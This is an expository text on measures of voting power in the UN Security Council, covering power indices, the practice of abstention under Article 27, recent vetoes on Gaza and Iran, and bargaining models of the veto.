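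The Shapley–Shubik index meets the requirement under every rule, but the Banzhaf index can fail it. Under [7; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1], voter 1 has a veto and can pass a proposal with voter 2 alone, so the requirement is that voter 1 have at least half the power. The Banzhaf counts are 9, 7, 1, 1 and 1, which give voter 1 9/19 of the power, or 47%. The Shapley–Shubik index gives voter 1 55%.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, argue that this does not count against the Banzhaf index, because the requirement concerns the price of a vote. The cheapest way for an outsider who knows nothing about the voters' views to get a proposal passed is to bribe a smallest winning coalition. Each veto player must be in it, while the other members may be replaceable, so a veto player's vote is worth at least an equal share of the total bribe. They conclude that a measure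 of what power is worth should meet the requirement, but a measure of influence need not.

Another proposed minimum is that a veto player's power, on a scale where a dictator has 1, should be at least 1/s, where s is the smallest number of votes that can pass a proposal. The Council needs nine votes, so the minimum there is 11.1%, but a permanent member's Banzhaf power, its chance of being decisive, is only 5.2%. The measure falls short because it doesn't count a veto when another permanent member also votes no. If China and Russia both vote against a draft that the other thirteen members support, their votes are the only reason it fails, but neither is decisive because the draft would still fail if only one of them switched.

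Abizadeh and Vetta's Recursive Measure gives partial credit in such cases. If a voter on the successful side is not decisive, its score is the average of the scores it would have if each member of that side, including itself, switched sides in turn, leaving out any switch that would reverse the outcome. In the example, China would score 1 if Russia switched, because China alone would then be blocking the draft, and 0 if China switched, because it would then be on the losing side. China and Russia therefore each get a half. For the whole Council, the measure is about 21.8% for a permanent member and 1.9% for a non-permanent one, which easily meets the minimum and gives a ratio of about 11 to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a government exercises power by blocking something that another government would have blocked anyway. This happens often enough in the Council to matter,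 and a measure that gives no credit for it understates the veto.

The Shapley–Shubik index fails another of Felsenthal and Machover's tests. They argue that adding a voter with a veto, with no other change to the rule, should not alter the ratio between the existing voters' power. Suppose a sixteenth member with a veto joined the Council, and a resolution still needed four non-permanent votes. The Banzhaf counts of the existing members would stay at 848 and 84, but the Shapley–Shubik ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's would rise from 105 to 157, because non-permanent members would now be pivotal only after six permanent members had arrived. Abizadeh and Vetta restrict the test to the part of a voter's power that comes from voting yes, and the index fails that version as well.

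### The Council before and after 1965

When Shapley and Shubik wrote, the Council had eleven members, and a substantive decision needed all five permanent members and two of the other six. In the earlier argument, the decisive non-permanent member was therefore the second to arrive instead of the fourth, and all five permanent members had to be among the first six arrivals. This happens in 6 of 462 arrangements, so the non-permanent members had 1.3% of the power between them. The Banzhaf counts under the old rule are 57 for each permanent member and 5 for each non-permanent member.

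| Measure | Eleven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, all non-permanent members | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Shapley–Shubik, each non-permanent member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Shapley–Shubik, each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Banzhaf index, all non-permanent members | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| Banzhaf index, each non-permanent member | 1.59% | 1.65% |
| Chance of being decisive, each non-permanent member | 0.49% | 0.51% |
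| Chance of being decisive, each permanent member | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Both indices show that the Council's enlargement gave the non-permanent members more power as a group, but they disagree about a single seat. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* points out that each non-permanent seat lost power by the Shapley–Shubik index, because the group's power is now split among ten members instead of six, and that the ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's rose from 91.2 to 105.25. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) uses the Banzhaf index and concludes that the enlargement gave non-permanent members more power.

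Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare different rules, because a member's share of power can rise even when every member's power falls. They recommend comparing the chance that a member's vote is decisive. For a non-permanent member, that chance also rose, but only from one vote pattern in 205 to one in 195. The enlargement's main effect on substantive decisions was therefore to let more governments hold a seat that still has little formal power.

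### Are all vote patterns equally likely?

The standard objection to these measures is that governments do not vote by tossing coins. If every vote pattern were equally likely, 2.6% of proposals would pass. In 2024 the Council adopted 46 resolutions and vetoes defeated seven drafts, so more than four in five drafts put to a vote passed. Part of the difference arises because sponsors negotiate over a text beforehand and often withdraw one that is sure to fail. Even so, the coin-tossing model describes the Council's voting poorly.

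Changing the model shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose that members still vote independently but each votes yes with some probability p other than a half:

| Probability of a yes | Proposals that pass | Permanent member decisive | Non-permanent member decisive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.02% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.51% | 10.1 |
| 75% | 23.6% | 31.5% | 0.21% | 154 |
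| 90% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 0.004% | about 18,000 |

As yes votes become rarer, the ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's falls towards 2.5, the Public Good Index's figure, because almost every proposal that passes does so with exactly nine votes. As yes votes become more common, the ratio grows without limit, because proposals collect more than enough non-permanent votes and only a veto is likely to block them. Assuming that yes and no votes are equally likely therefore makes non-permanent members look more influential than they would be in a Council where most members usually vote yes.

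The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both give a voter's chance of being decisive, but under different assumptions. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) cites a 1977 result by Philip Straffin, in which the Banzhaf measure assumes that voters are independent and the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that they are homogeneous, meaning that all share the same probability of voting yes and every value of it is equally likely. If voters were homogeneous, 16.5% of proposals in the Security Council would pass. The paper prefers the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU's Council of Ministers because governments there tend to have similar preferences. Felsenthal and Machover object that the index treats voters as clones, which adds a claim about their preferences that does not come from the voting rule. The index also fits the Security Council badly when China and Russia oppose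 what the three Western permanent members support.

Banzhaf denied that the counts assumed anything about how likely the combinations were. Felsenthal and Machover reply that there is no reason to count every combination equally without such an assumption. Penrose admitted that random voting did not match the facts as people usually saw them, but argued that a representative's future decisions are so hard to predict that voting is more random than it looks.

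Felsenthal and Machover defend the measures mainly by distinguishing *a priori* power, which a voter has "by virtue of the rule", from actual power, which also depends on members' preferences and on the issues that come up. Coin-tossing represents ignorance of those preferences and is not a forecast of how members will vote. On this view, the Council's real adoption rate is not evidence against the 2.6% figure, just as frequent disagreement between Russia and the United States does not change the Charter.

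This defence works for comparing rules, which may outlast many changes of government and alliance. It also means that the 5.2% figure does not measure how often France's vote settles a matter. Two results hold even without the assumption of equal likelihood. A permanent member's power to prevent is 100% whatever the probabilities, and if all members vote independently with the same probability of a yes, a permanent member is always more than 2.5 times as likely to be decisive as a non-permanent member.

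The yes-or-no model also leaves out abstention, and changing the probabilities cannot fix that. Felsenthal and Machover argue that Shapley misrepresented the Council by treating it as a simple game, because a permanent member that abstains neither supports a resolution nor vetoes it.

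## What changes when members can abstain?

Since 1946, permanent members have blocked substantive drafts only by voting against them, although Article 27 of the Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, that wording would let any of the five defeat a draft by abstaining, and the yes-or-no formula would be correct with each abstention counted as a no. The actual practice changes the formula, gives "veto" two possible meanings, and narrows the gap in power between permanent and elected members.

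### How abstention stopped being a veto

At the San Francisco conference, the future permanent members gave the impression that substantive decisions would need a yes vote from each of them. Some early legal commentaries took the same view, as Sievers and Daws (2020) recount in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*. In private, the five were still debating what effect a voluntary abstention should have, and some of them changed their minds.

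The Council established through its own votes that a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. On 29 April 1946, the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain. Its representative said that a no vote would make adoption impossible, which implied that an abstention would not, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. In August 1947, the British representative announced an abstention on Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat it as a veto. The president, from Syria, replied that this was "now jurisprudence in the Security Council", and no member objected. Dozens of similar abstentions followed, and each of the permanent members at the time abstained on at least one resolution that passed.

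Members can also attend a meeting without taking part in the vote, or stay away. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, write that non-participation was first treated as something other than a veto in 1947, and absence in 1950. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began a boycott of the Council because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat. It was still away in June, when North Korea invaded the South and the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The Soviet Union called these decisions illegal because a permanent member had been absent, but the Council stood by them. Like an abstainer, an absent member could have voted no but didn't. Absence is weaker evidence of consent than abstention, though, since a member may stay away in protest, as the Soviet Union did.

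Members still use non-participation, which has the same effect on the count as an abstention. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the website of Sievers and Daws's handbook, it can be a protest, or a way for a permanent member to show firm opposition without blocking a resolution.

The International Court of Justice (1971) considered abstention in its advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying. Two permanent members had abstained on the Council's resolution requesting the opinion, and South Africa argued that this made the resolution invalid. The Court rejected the argument, finding that rulings by the Council's presidents and the positions of its members had over a long period "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption. A permanent member that wanted to stop a resolution had "only to cast a negative vote". The practice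 had also continued unchanged after the amendment of Article 27 in 1965, and the UN's members had generally accepted it.

The Court based this reading of "concurring votes" on what members had done, and did not claim that the phrase obviously meant this. The evidence of that practice was strong, because the permanent members themselves had given up the reading that would have given them more power. The reasoning is harder to extend to the Soviet boycott, because the Soviet Union disputed the result.

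### The rule with three choices

Long after abstention had become routine, many studies of voting power still assumed that members could only vote yes or no. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, suggest that this may be a case of "theory-laden observation", in which scholars saw only two choices in the rule because their model had only two.

One Boolean variable per member is no longer enough. Let y be 1 if a member votes yes and n be 1 if it votes no. An abstention makes both 0, and the two can never both be 1. If members 1 to 5 are the permanent ones, the rule is

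f = (NOT n1)(NOT n2)(NOT n3)(NOT n4)(NOT n5) AND (at least 9 of y1 to y15).

A permanent member's no vote makes its factor 0 and defeats the draft. Its yes vote appears only in the count, where it has the same weight as any other member's. If nobody abstains, NOT n is the same as y, and the formula reduces to the one for yes-or-no voting.

The second part is the rule for procedural decisions. A substantive draft therefore passes if it would pass as a procedural one and no permanent member votes no. The rule also stays monotone if a move from no to abstention, or from abstention to yes, counts as an increase in support, because no such move can defeat a draft.

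Each member now has three restrictions, one for each choice. In the table, "no other veto" means that none of the other permanent members votes no, and "no veto" means that none of the five does.

| Member | If it votes yes | If it abstains | If it votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | no other veto AND at least 8 of the other 14 vote yes | no other veto AND at least 9 of the other 14 vote yes | 0 |
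| Non-permanent | no veto AND at least 8 of the other 14 vote yes | no veto AND at least 9 of the other 14 vote yes | same as for abstention |

All three columns differ for a permanent member, but the last two are the same for a non-permanent member. A non-permanent member's choice between abstaining and voting no therefore never affects the outcome, though it may matter diplomatically.

When members can only vote yes or no, a veto player's no defeats any proposal, which is the same as saying that nothing passes without that player's yes. When members can also abstain, a voter can have the first power without the second. The permanent members have only the first, which is what people normally mean by a veto. Freixas and Palacios (2008), in *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention*, call the second a "yes-veto", which no Council member has.

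When members can abstain, a minimal winning pattern consists of any nine yes votes, with the remaining permanent members abstaining and the remaining non-permanent members voting no. There are 5,005 such patterns, compared with 210 under yes-or-no voting. Procedural votes also have 5,005 minimal winning coalitions. Any seven members, permanent or not, can also block a draft by withholding their yes votes.

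### Can the elected members pass a resolution alone?

If all five permanent members abstain, any nine of the ten elected members can pass a draft. This became possible only with the enlargement.

The closest real case is resolution 344, on a proposed peace conference for the Middle East, which the Council adopted on 15 December 1973. All ten non-permanent members voted yes. Sievers and Daws record that China did not take part in the vote and the other four permanent members abstained. The resolution passed without any permanent member's support. The formula treats the case as five abstentions because non-participation counts in the same way.

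Resolution 2504, which renewed permission to deliver aid to Syria through two border crossings, came close to repeating this in January 2020. France and the ten elected members voted yes, while China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Sievers and Daws report that some observers wondered whether the resolution would have failed if France had also abstained, since no permanent member would then have cast a "concurring" vote. Sievers and Daws conclude from past practice and the Namibia opinion that it would have passed.

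By one count, four permanent members had abstained on an adopted resolution only three times before. The earliest case was a 1965 resolution on Southern Rhodesia, when the Council had eleven members and a resolution needed seven votes. With four members abstaining, all seven others had to vote yes.

Such votes don't show that the elected members can govern the Council when they agree, because each of the five permanent members must still choose not to vote no, and any of them can change its mind up to the moment of voting.

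### Voting games with more than two choices

Felsenthal and Machover (1996) added abstention to the theory of voting games in *Ternary Voting Games*. In a *ternary voting game*, each voter votes yes, votes no or abstains, and the rule specifies whether the proposal passes for each combination of these choices. Any simple voting game can be treated as a ternary one, but not the other way round. The paper also extends the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices to ternary games.

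In *Weighted voting, abstention, and multiple levels of approval*, Freixas and Zwicker (2003) extended voting rules to allow any number of ordered levels of approval for voters and any number of levels for the result. A (j, k) game has j levels for voters and k for the result, so a simple voting game is a (2, 2) game and the Council's rule is a (3, 2) game. A weighted (j, k) rule gives each voter one weight per level of approval. Only the differences between a voter's weights matter, so the weight for abstention can be set at zero.

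The Council then has a quota of 9. Every member's yes weighs 1, a non-permanent member's no weighs 0, and a permanent member's no weighs −6. A weight of −6 is just enough for one permanent member to block a draft that all fourteen others vote for, since the total is 14 − 6 = 8, one short of the quota. With a weight of −5, the draft would pass.

For yes and no votes, these weights are equivalent to the old ones. Under [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, ..., 1], a permanent member's yes weighs 7 and its no weighs 0. Subtracting 6 from both gives 1 and −6, and subtracting 6 for each of the five permanent members lowers the quota from 39 to 9. Only the weight for abstention is new. On the literal reading of the Charter, a permanent member's abstention would weigh −6, like a no, but in practice it weighs 0.

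Abstention also allows more than one kind of dummy and dictator. In *Power in voting rules with abstention*, Freixas and Lucchetti (2014) treat the step from yes to abstention separately from the step from abstention to no. A voter can be a dummy for one step but not the other. The Council's non-permanent members, for example, are dummies only for the second step. A dictator can also take two forms. Under f = y1, a proposal passes exactly when voter 1 votes yes, while under f = NOT n1 it passes unless voter 1 votes no. In both cases, every other voter is a dummy for both steps.

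When members can abstain, the power to help pass a proposal can be separate from the power to block it by voting no. In one example, a proposal passes if voter 1 or voter 2 votes yes and voter 3 does not vote no. Voter 3 can block any proposal but cannot help one pass, because its yes has the same effect as abstaining. Voters 1 and 2 can help a proposal pass, but their no votes have the same effect as abstaining. A permanent member of the Security Council has both kinds of power, because its yes counts towards the nine votes needed and its no is a veto.

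### How much power does abstention leave?

If all fifteen members choose among yes, no and abstention with equal probability, there are 3^15 = 14,348,907 vote patterns, and a draft passes in 146,796 of them (1.02%). All five permanent members vote yes in 26,025 of the passing patterns, so about four in five passing patterns include at least one abstention by a permanent member. All five permanent members abstain in 21 passing patterns.

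The yes-or-no model gave a higher adoption probability, 2.6%, although the rule with abstention is more lenient. In the model with abstention, each member votes yes only a third of the time, so reaching nine votes is much harder.

Freixas and Lucchetti measure a member's power by counting the patterns of the other fourteen votes in which the member changes the outcome by moving from yes to abstention or from abstention to no. A non-permanent member's move from yes to abstention changes the outcome when exactly eight others vote yes and no permanent member votes no, which happens in 53,154 patterns. A permanent member's move from yes to abstention changes the outcome in 69,876 patterns. Its move from abstention to no does so in another 38,460, where the draft resolution has nine or more votes without it and no other permanent member votes no. The totals are 108,336 for a permanent member and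 53,154 for a non-permanent one, out of 4,782,969 patterns.

A permanent member's yes is more useful than a non-permanent member's, even though both have weight 1, because a yes can help a draft only if nobody vetoes it. A non-permanent member needs all five permanent members to refrain from voting no, while a permanent member needs only the other four to refrain, because it controls the fifth vote itself.

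Felsenthal and Machover model the same rule differently. They give only the permanent members three equally likely choices, and give the others an even chance of yes or no, since a non-permanent member's abstention has the same effect as a no. A resolution passes in 9,949 of the 248,832 voting patterns, or 4.0%. Procedural decisions also have 9,949 winning coalitions. If no permanent member votes no, each must either vote yes or abstain, so all fifteen members have two choices and nine yes votes are enough, as in a procedural vote.

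| Measure | Model | Permanent member | Non-permanent member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | three choices for all | 2.27% | 1.11% | 2.0 |
| Power to prevent | three choices for all | 100% | 36.2% | 2.8 |
| Power to initiate | three choices for all | 1.25% | 0.75% | 1.7 |
| Chance of being decisive | three choices for permanent members only | 7.8% | 2.4% | 3.2 |
| Power to prevent | three choices for permanent members only | 100% | 30.2% | 3.3 |

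Under yes-or-no voting, the ratio was 10.1 on all three measures. Freixas and Palacios, who calculated the first three rows, emphasise that with abstention the measures are no longer proportional to one another, so the choice between them matters more. A permanent member's power to prevent is still 100%, because every adopted draft would have failed if that member had voted no.

Felsenthal and Machover also give a Banzhaf index of 10.4% for each permanent member and 4.8% for each non-permanent one, a ratio of only 2.2. Under their own assumptions, this ratio understates the difference because it compares raw counts with different totals. A permanent member is decisive in 6,476 of 82,944 patterns of the other members' votes, and a non-permanent member in 3,003 of 124,416. The ratio of their chances of being decisive is therefore 3.2.

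Either way, the large drop from 10 depends heavily on assuming that permanent members abstain a third of the time, which Felsenthal and Machover themselves call debatable. If each instead abstains one time in ten and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability, while the non-permanent members still vote yes or no at random, the ratio is about 5.8. If permanent members never abstain, it returns to 10.1. The voting rule alone doesn't determine the size of the gap between permanent and non-permanent members, but it is safe to conclude that ignoring abstention exaggerates it.

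### Three real votes

Votes on the wars in Gaza and Iran have met or failed the two conditions for adoption, at least nine yes votes and no permanent member voting no, in different combinations. A member could have changed a result alone if voting differently, with all other votes the same, would have reversed it.

| Draft | Yes | No | Abstentions | Permanent members voting no | Could have changed the result alone |
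|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 20 November 2024 | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States | United States |
| Strait of Hormuz, 7 April 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | China, Russia | nobody |
| Iran war, 11 March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 9 | United States | nobody |

The first draft, which the ten elected members put forward, demanded an immediate and unconditional ceasefire in Gaza. UN Geneva's *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council* reports that only the United States opposed it. Its representative objected that the text did not tie the ceasefire to the release of the hostages held by Hamas. The draft would have passed if the United States had abstained. None of the fourteen supporters could have changed the result by voting differently, because the US veto defeated the draft even though it had five more votes than it needed.

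The Hormuz draft, from Bahrain and other Arab states, encouraged countries to coordinate the defence of shipping through the strait. According to UN News' *Security Council: Russia and China veto resolution on Strait of Hormuz*, Colombia and Pakistan abstained. The draft had 11 votes in favour, two more than it needed. If only one of Russia and China had abstained, the other's veto would still have blocked it. If both had abstained, it would have passed. Each could block the draft whatever the other did, yet by the usual measures neither was decisive. Abizadeh and Vetta designed their Recursive Measure to give partial credit in such cases.

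*Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the resolution's sponsors first proposed to authorise "all necessary means", UN wording that includes military action. They then limited this to defensive means, and finally removed the authorisation, hoping that Russia and China would abstain. Both had abstained on 11 March, when the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours by 13 votes to none. That resolution would have failed if the Charter's "concurring votes" meant yes votes. On 17 September 2026, the Council again split eleven in favour, two against and two abstaining, with Russia and China opposed. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that this vote ended an attempt to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran.

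The third vote in the table was on a Russian draft about the military escalation in the Middle East. Russia, China, Somalia and Pakistan voted yes, the United States and Latvia voted no, and the other nine members abstained, including France and the United Kingdom. By the usual convention this was not a veto, although the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the United States had vetoed the draft. Tallies of vetoes leave out drafts that get fewer than nine yes votes, because the permanent member's no vote did not decide the outcome. If the United States had abstained, this draft would still have been five votes short. With five more yes votes, it would still have failed unless the United States also dropped its opposition.

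Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, applied the convention to a similar vote on 30 October 2026. A Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara received three yes votes, one no and eleven abstentions. Lederer wrote that the United States did not have to use its veto because the draft lacked the required nine votes.

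The convention is sensible for counting how often a veto defeats a draft, but it describes a single vote, not a member's status. The United States was still a veto player on 11 March, because its no vote would have defeated any substantive draft.

### When a party to a dispute must abstain

Article 27 also requires that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related paragraph on regional arrangements. The rule applies to both permanent and non-permanent members. It does not apply to procedural decisions or to enforcement measures such as sanctions under Chapter VII.

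This clause is a problem for the literal reading of "concurring votes". If an abstention by a permanent member always defeated a draft, the Council could never adopt a decision on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which a permanent member was a party, because that member would have to abstain. Sievers and Daws note that members accepted from the outset that these obligatory abstentions would not block a resolution, so even the original rule needed abstention as a third choice, distinct from yes and no.

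Suppose that permanent member 1 is the party. The rule for that decision becomes

f = (NOT n2)(NOT n3)(NOT n4)(NOT n5) AND (at least 9 of y2 to y15).

A permanent member that always abstains becomes a dummy, because the outcome no longer depends on its vote. The other four permanent members keep their vetoes. A resolution still needs nine yes votes, which must now come from the other fourteen members.

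A non-permanent member that opposes a draft loses nothing by having to abstain under the clause, because its abstention has the same effect as a no. One that favours the draft loses its yes. The clause therefore has its greatest effect on a permanent member that would otherwise veto a settlement and so judge its own cause.

Members obeyed the clause at first. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists six members that have stayed out of a vote while accepting, openly or by implication, that the clause applied: France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Argentina. In February 1946, France and the United Kingdom objected when the president ruled that they had a dispute with Lebanon and Syria, but they did not vote. The United Kingdom abstained in 1947 on its disputes with Albania, over the Corfu Channel, and with Egypt. India and Pakistan each abstained on every decision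 about their conflict that was put to a vote while they sat on the Council in the early 1950s. The last clear case was in June 1960, when Argentina did not vote on a resolution about Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina.

The clause was easy to neglect, partly because it does not define a "dispute" or a "party". Members have argued over whether a state that gives strong support to one side is a party too. The International Court of Justice added a further hurdle in its Namibia opinion, after South Africa had also invoked the clause. The Court said the clause applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation", and no state had asked it to do otherwise.

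Someone must therefore raise the issue before the vote. Permanent members have little reason to do so, because they may be parties to the next dispute. According to Security Council Report, the United Kingdom in 1947 was the only permanent member ever to show an interest in raising it. If the decision that a dispute exists is itself a matter of substance, the accused member could also veto that decision and then the draft, much as in a double veto. A ruling by the president could prevent this, as it did in 1946, but only if other members support it.

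The clause also covers only decisions under Chapter VI, and drafts often leave their legal basis unclear. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on the referendum it was planning in Crimea, and no Council member raised the clause. Norway raised it after Russia's veto of February 2022, arguing that "in the spirit of the Charter" Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute. Security Council Report describes growing pressure since then to follow the clause. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members called for full adherence to Article 27(3). In a debate in November 2025, nine states from outside the Council, some of them speaking for larger groups, called for members to obey the clause, but no Council member joined them.

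Lawyers disagree about whether the clause on obligatory abstention has expired. In 2014, Security Council Report wrote that obligatory abstentions "seem to have vanished under a tacit agreement". The legal scholar Akira Kato, whose work Security Council Report cites in its 2026 study, replies that there is no such agreement and that members remain bound. The Namibia opinion supports Kato's view. The Court accepted voluntary abstention because the practice was uniform and UN members had generally accepted it. Members have neglected obligatory abstention almost as regularly since 1960, but states continue to protest against this.

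## What does a veto win in bargaining, and do non-permanent members get anything?

The non-permanent members of the Security Council look stronger in models that allow abstention than in yes-or-no models, but they look weakest in theories of bargaining. Power indices measure how often a member's vote decides the outcome, while bargaining theories predict what a member can get in exchange for its vote. The simplest of these theories predict that the ten non-permanent members get nothing. Yet governments compete hard for those seats, and the foreign aid they receive tends to rise when they win one.

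### Dividing a prize

Suppose that passing a proposal wins a prize worth 1, which the voters can divide as they like. A division is a list of payments, none negative, that add up to 1. If the members of a winning coalition together receive less than 1, they can *improve* on the division by passing their own proposal and sharing the whole prize so that each of them gets more. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on.

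In a committee of three that decides by majority, the core is empty. If voters 1 and 2 take half the prize each, voter 3 can offer voter 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Voter 1 can then offer voter 3 half, and so on. Some pair can improve on any division, because the three pairs' combined shares always add up to 2. At least one pair therefore gets no more than two-thirds of the prize, and its members could take all of it by voting together.

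A veto player ends this cycle. The core is the set of divisions that give the whole prize to the veto players, so a rule without a veto player has an empty core.

To prove this, take any division in the core and any voter i who receives something. A coalition without i receives less than 1, so it must be losing, since a winning coalition could take the whole prize and give each member more. Every winning coalition therefore contains i, so i has a veto. Only veto players therefore receive anything, and since somebody must receive something, a rule with a non-empty core has a veto player. Conversely, if the veto players share the whole prize, every winning coalition already receives 1, because it contains all of them, and no coalition can improve.

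The proof does not rely on monotonicity, so the theorem also holds when an extra yes vote can defeat a proposal.

On substantive matters, the five permanent members get the whole prize in the core and the ten others get nothing. If a non-permanent member asks for even a hundredth of the prize, the five can replace it with one of the others. Any division among the five is in the core, including an equal split and one that gives everything to France. On procedural matters, the core is empty. For example, an equal split among all fifteen gives any nine members only 60% of the prize, and those nine could take the rest.

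Nine of the ten non-permanent members could pass a resolution if all five permanent members abstained, but this does not help them in bargaining, because a permanent member that receives nothing has an incentive to vote no.

### How long the talks last

The core does not account for the timing of offers, but other models describe bargaining in rounds. In each round, one member proposes a division and the others vote on it, and the talks continue if it fails. Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, analysed committees with vetoes in this way and concluded that players without a veto earn zero in equilibrium. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, specifies that their share falls to zero as the loss from delaying an agreement becomes negligible.

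A simple version for the Council shows why. In each round, one of the fifteen members, chosen at random, proposes how to divide a prize. The proposal passes if all five permanent members and at least four others accept it. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of rounds, the prize is lost. Each member cares only about its own share and accepts any offer at least as large as the share it expects from waiting. A proposer that needs votes from non-permanent members chooses those members at random.

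In the last round, members gain nothing by refusing an offer, so the proposer can keep the whole prize. Every member is equally likely to be the proposer, so the ten non-permanent members together get two-thirds of the prize on average.

One round earlier, the result depends on who proposes. A non-permanent proposer must offer the five permanent members what they expect from waiting. The ten non-permanent members, as a group, therefore still get what they expected, although the proposer gains at the expense of the others it leaves out. A permanent proposer makes offers to only four of the ten, so the group gets 40% of what it expected. Non-permanent members propose two-thirds of the time, so each extra round multiplies the group's expected share by 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8.

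| Rounds before the deadline | All ten non-permanent members | Each non-permanent member | Each permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 2.7% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19.8% |

With twenty rounds of bargaining, the ten non-permanent members together get about half of the 1.9% that the Shapley–Shubik index gives them. A near deadline protects them because a permanent member gains little by waiting for its own turn to propose. Winter considers both deadlines and additional seats without a veto as ways to limit the power of veto members.

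The right to propose matters as much as the deadline. If only permanent members could make proposals, the ten non-permanent members would expect nothing in the last round, and so nothing in any earlier one. In practice, France, the United Kingdom and the United States draft the texts on many of the Council's subjects, so this example overstates what the ten can expect by giving every member an equal chance to propose.

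In these models, bargaining ends once the members agree, but many Council decisions, such as sanctions, stay in force until the members agree to change them. Nunnari models this with three players, one of whom has a veto. In each period, a randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and the proposal needs the support of the veto player and one other player. If it fails, the previous period's division applies again.

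In the equilibrium that Nunnari constructs, the veto player's share approaches the whole sum from any starting point, but only over an unlimited number of periods. Other players demand immediate compensation for agreeing to a larger share for the veto player, because it weakens their position in all later bargaining. More patient players care more about the future, so they demand more, which slows the process. Patience therefore protects players without a veto here, whereas in Winter's model it makes them lose their share.

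Sometimes the veto player accepts a smaller share for a while. If both other players have a share, it can join one in taking away the other's. Later it needs only one partner and can win the support of whoever has least by offering them a share.

The veto player does not always end up with everything. Nunnari notes that many other divisions can last when the players are patient enough. In a 2017 model by Daniel Diermeier and colleagues, which Nunnari discusses, the players divide indivisible objects, and the stable divisions are those that give the two players without a veto equal amounts. These two protect each other because if either let the other lose out, its own share would be taken next.

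Laboratory experiments support the direction of these predictions but not the extreme result. In Nunnari's experiment with the three-player game, the veto player's share grew over time, and faster in less patient committees, but most agreements still paid one of the other two players. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. The players without a veto were much more willing to compromise.

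### What a veto does for stability

The empty core of the committee of three is an example of a cycle, in which every agreement loses to another. Cycles can also arise when there is no money to divide. Suppose three voters must choose between drafts A, B and C. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

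The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed in 1979 how many options a voting rule can handle before cycles become possible. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. In the committee of three it is 3, because any two winning pairs share a voter but no voter belongs to all three. Cycles can occur if and only if the number of options is at least the Nakamura number.

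In a cycle of m options, m winning coalitions each prefer one option to the next. If m is smaller than the Nakamura number, some voter belongs to all m coalitions and would have to prefer A to B, B to C and so on back to A, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking. If m equals the Nakamura number, there are m winning coalitions with no member in common. Every voter is then missing from at least one coalition and need not share its preference, so all the voters can have consistent rankings even though the group's preferences form a cycle.

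For the Council's procedural decisions, the Nakamura number is also 3. A winning coalition of nine leaves out six members, so two such coalitions leave out at most twelve, while three can leave out all fifteen. For substantive decisions, all winning coalitions share the five permanent members, so the Nakamura number is infinite and the Council cannot cycle, however many drafts it considers.

This kind of stability often means deadlock. If the permanent members rank three drafts in conflicting orders, no draft defeats another, and the status quo remains.

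*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of voting rule. Suppose voters care only about their own power, and a minimal winning coalition replaces the rule whenever the change would benefit at least one of its members and harm none of them. Majority rule would then not last in the committee of three, because voters 1 and 2 could replace it with x1x2, which would raise each one's Shapley–Shubik index from a third to a half and turn voter 3 into a dummy.

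The paper proves that every stable rule, meaning one safe from such a replacement, has a veto player, and that every oligarchy is stable. The Council's rule has five veto players but is not an oligarchy, so the theorem doesn't settle whether it is stable. The paper also considers organisations that, like the UN, use a separate rule for changing their rules. Amending the Charter requires the consent of the five permanent members and of two-thirds of all UN members. Neither the paper's conditions for stability nor its conditions for instability cover this combination, because the consent of the five is necessary but not sufficient.

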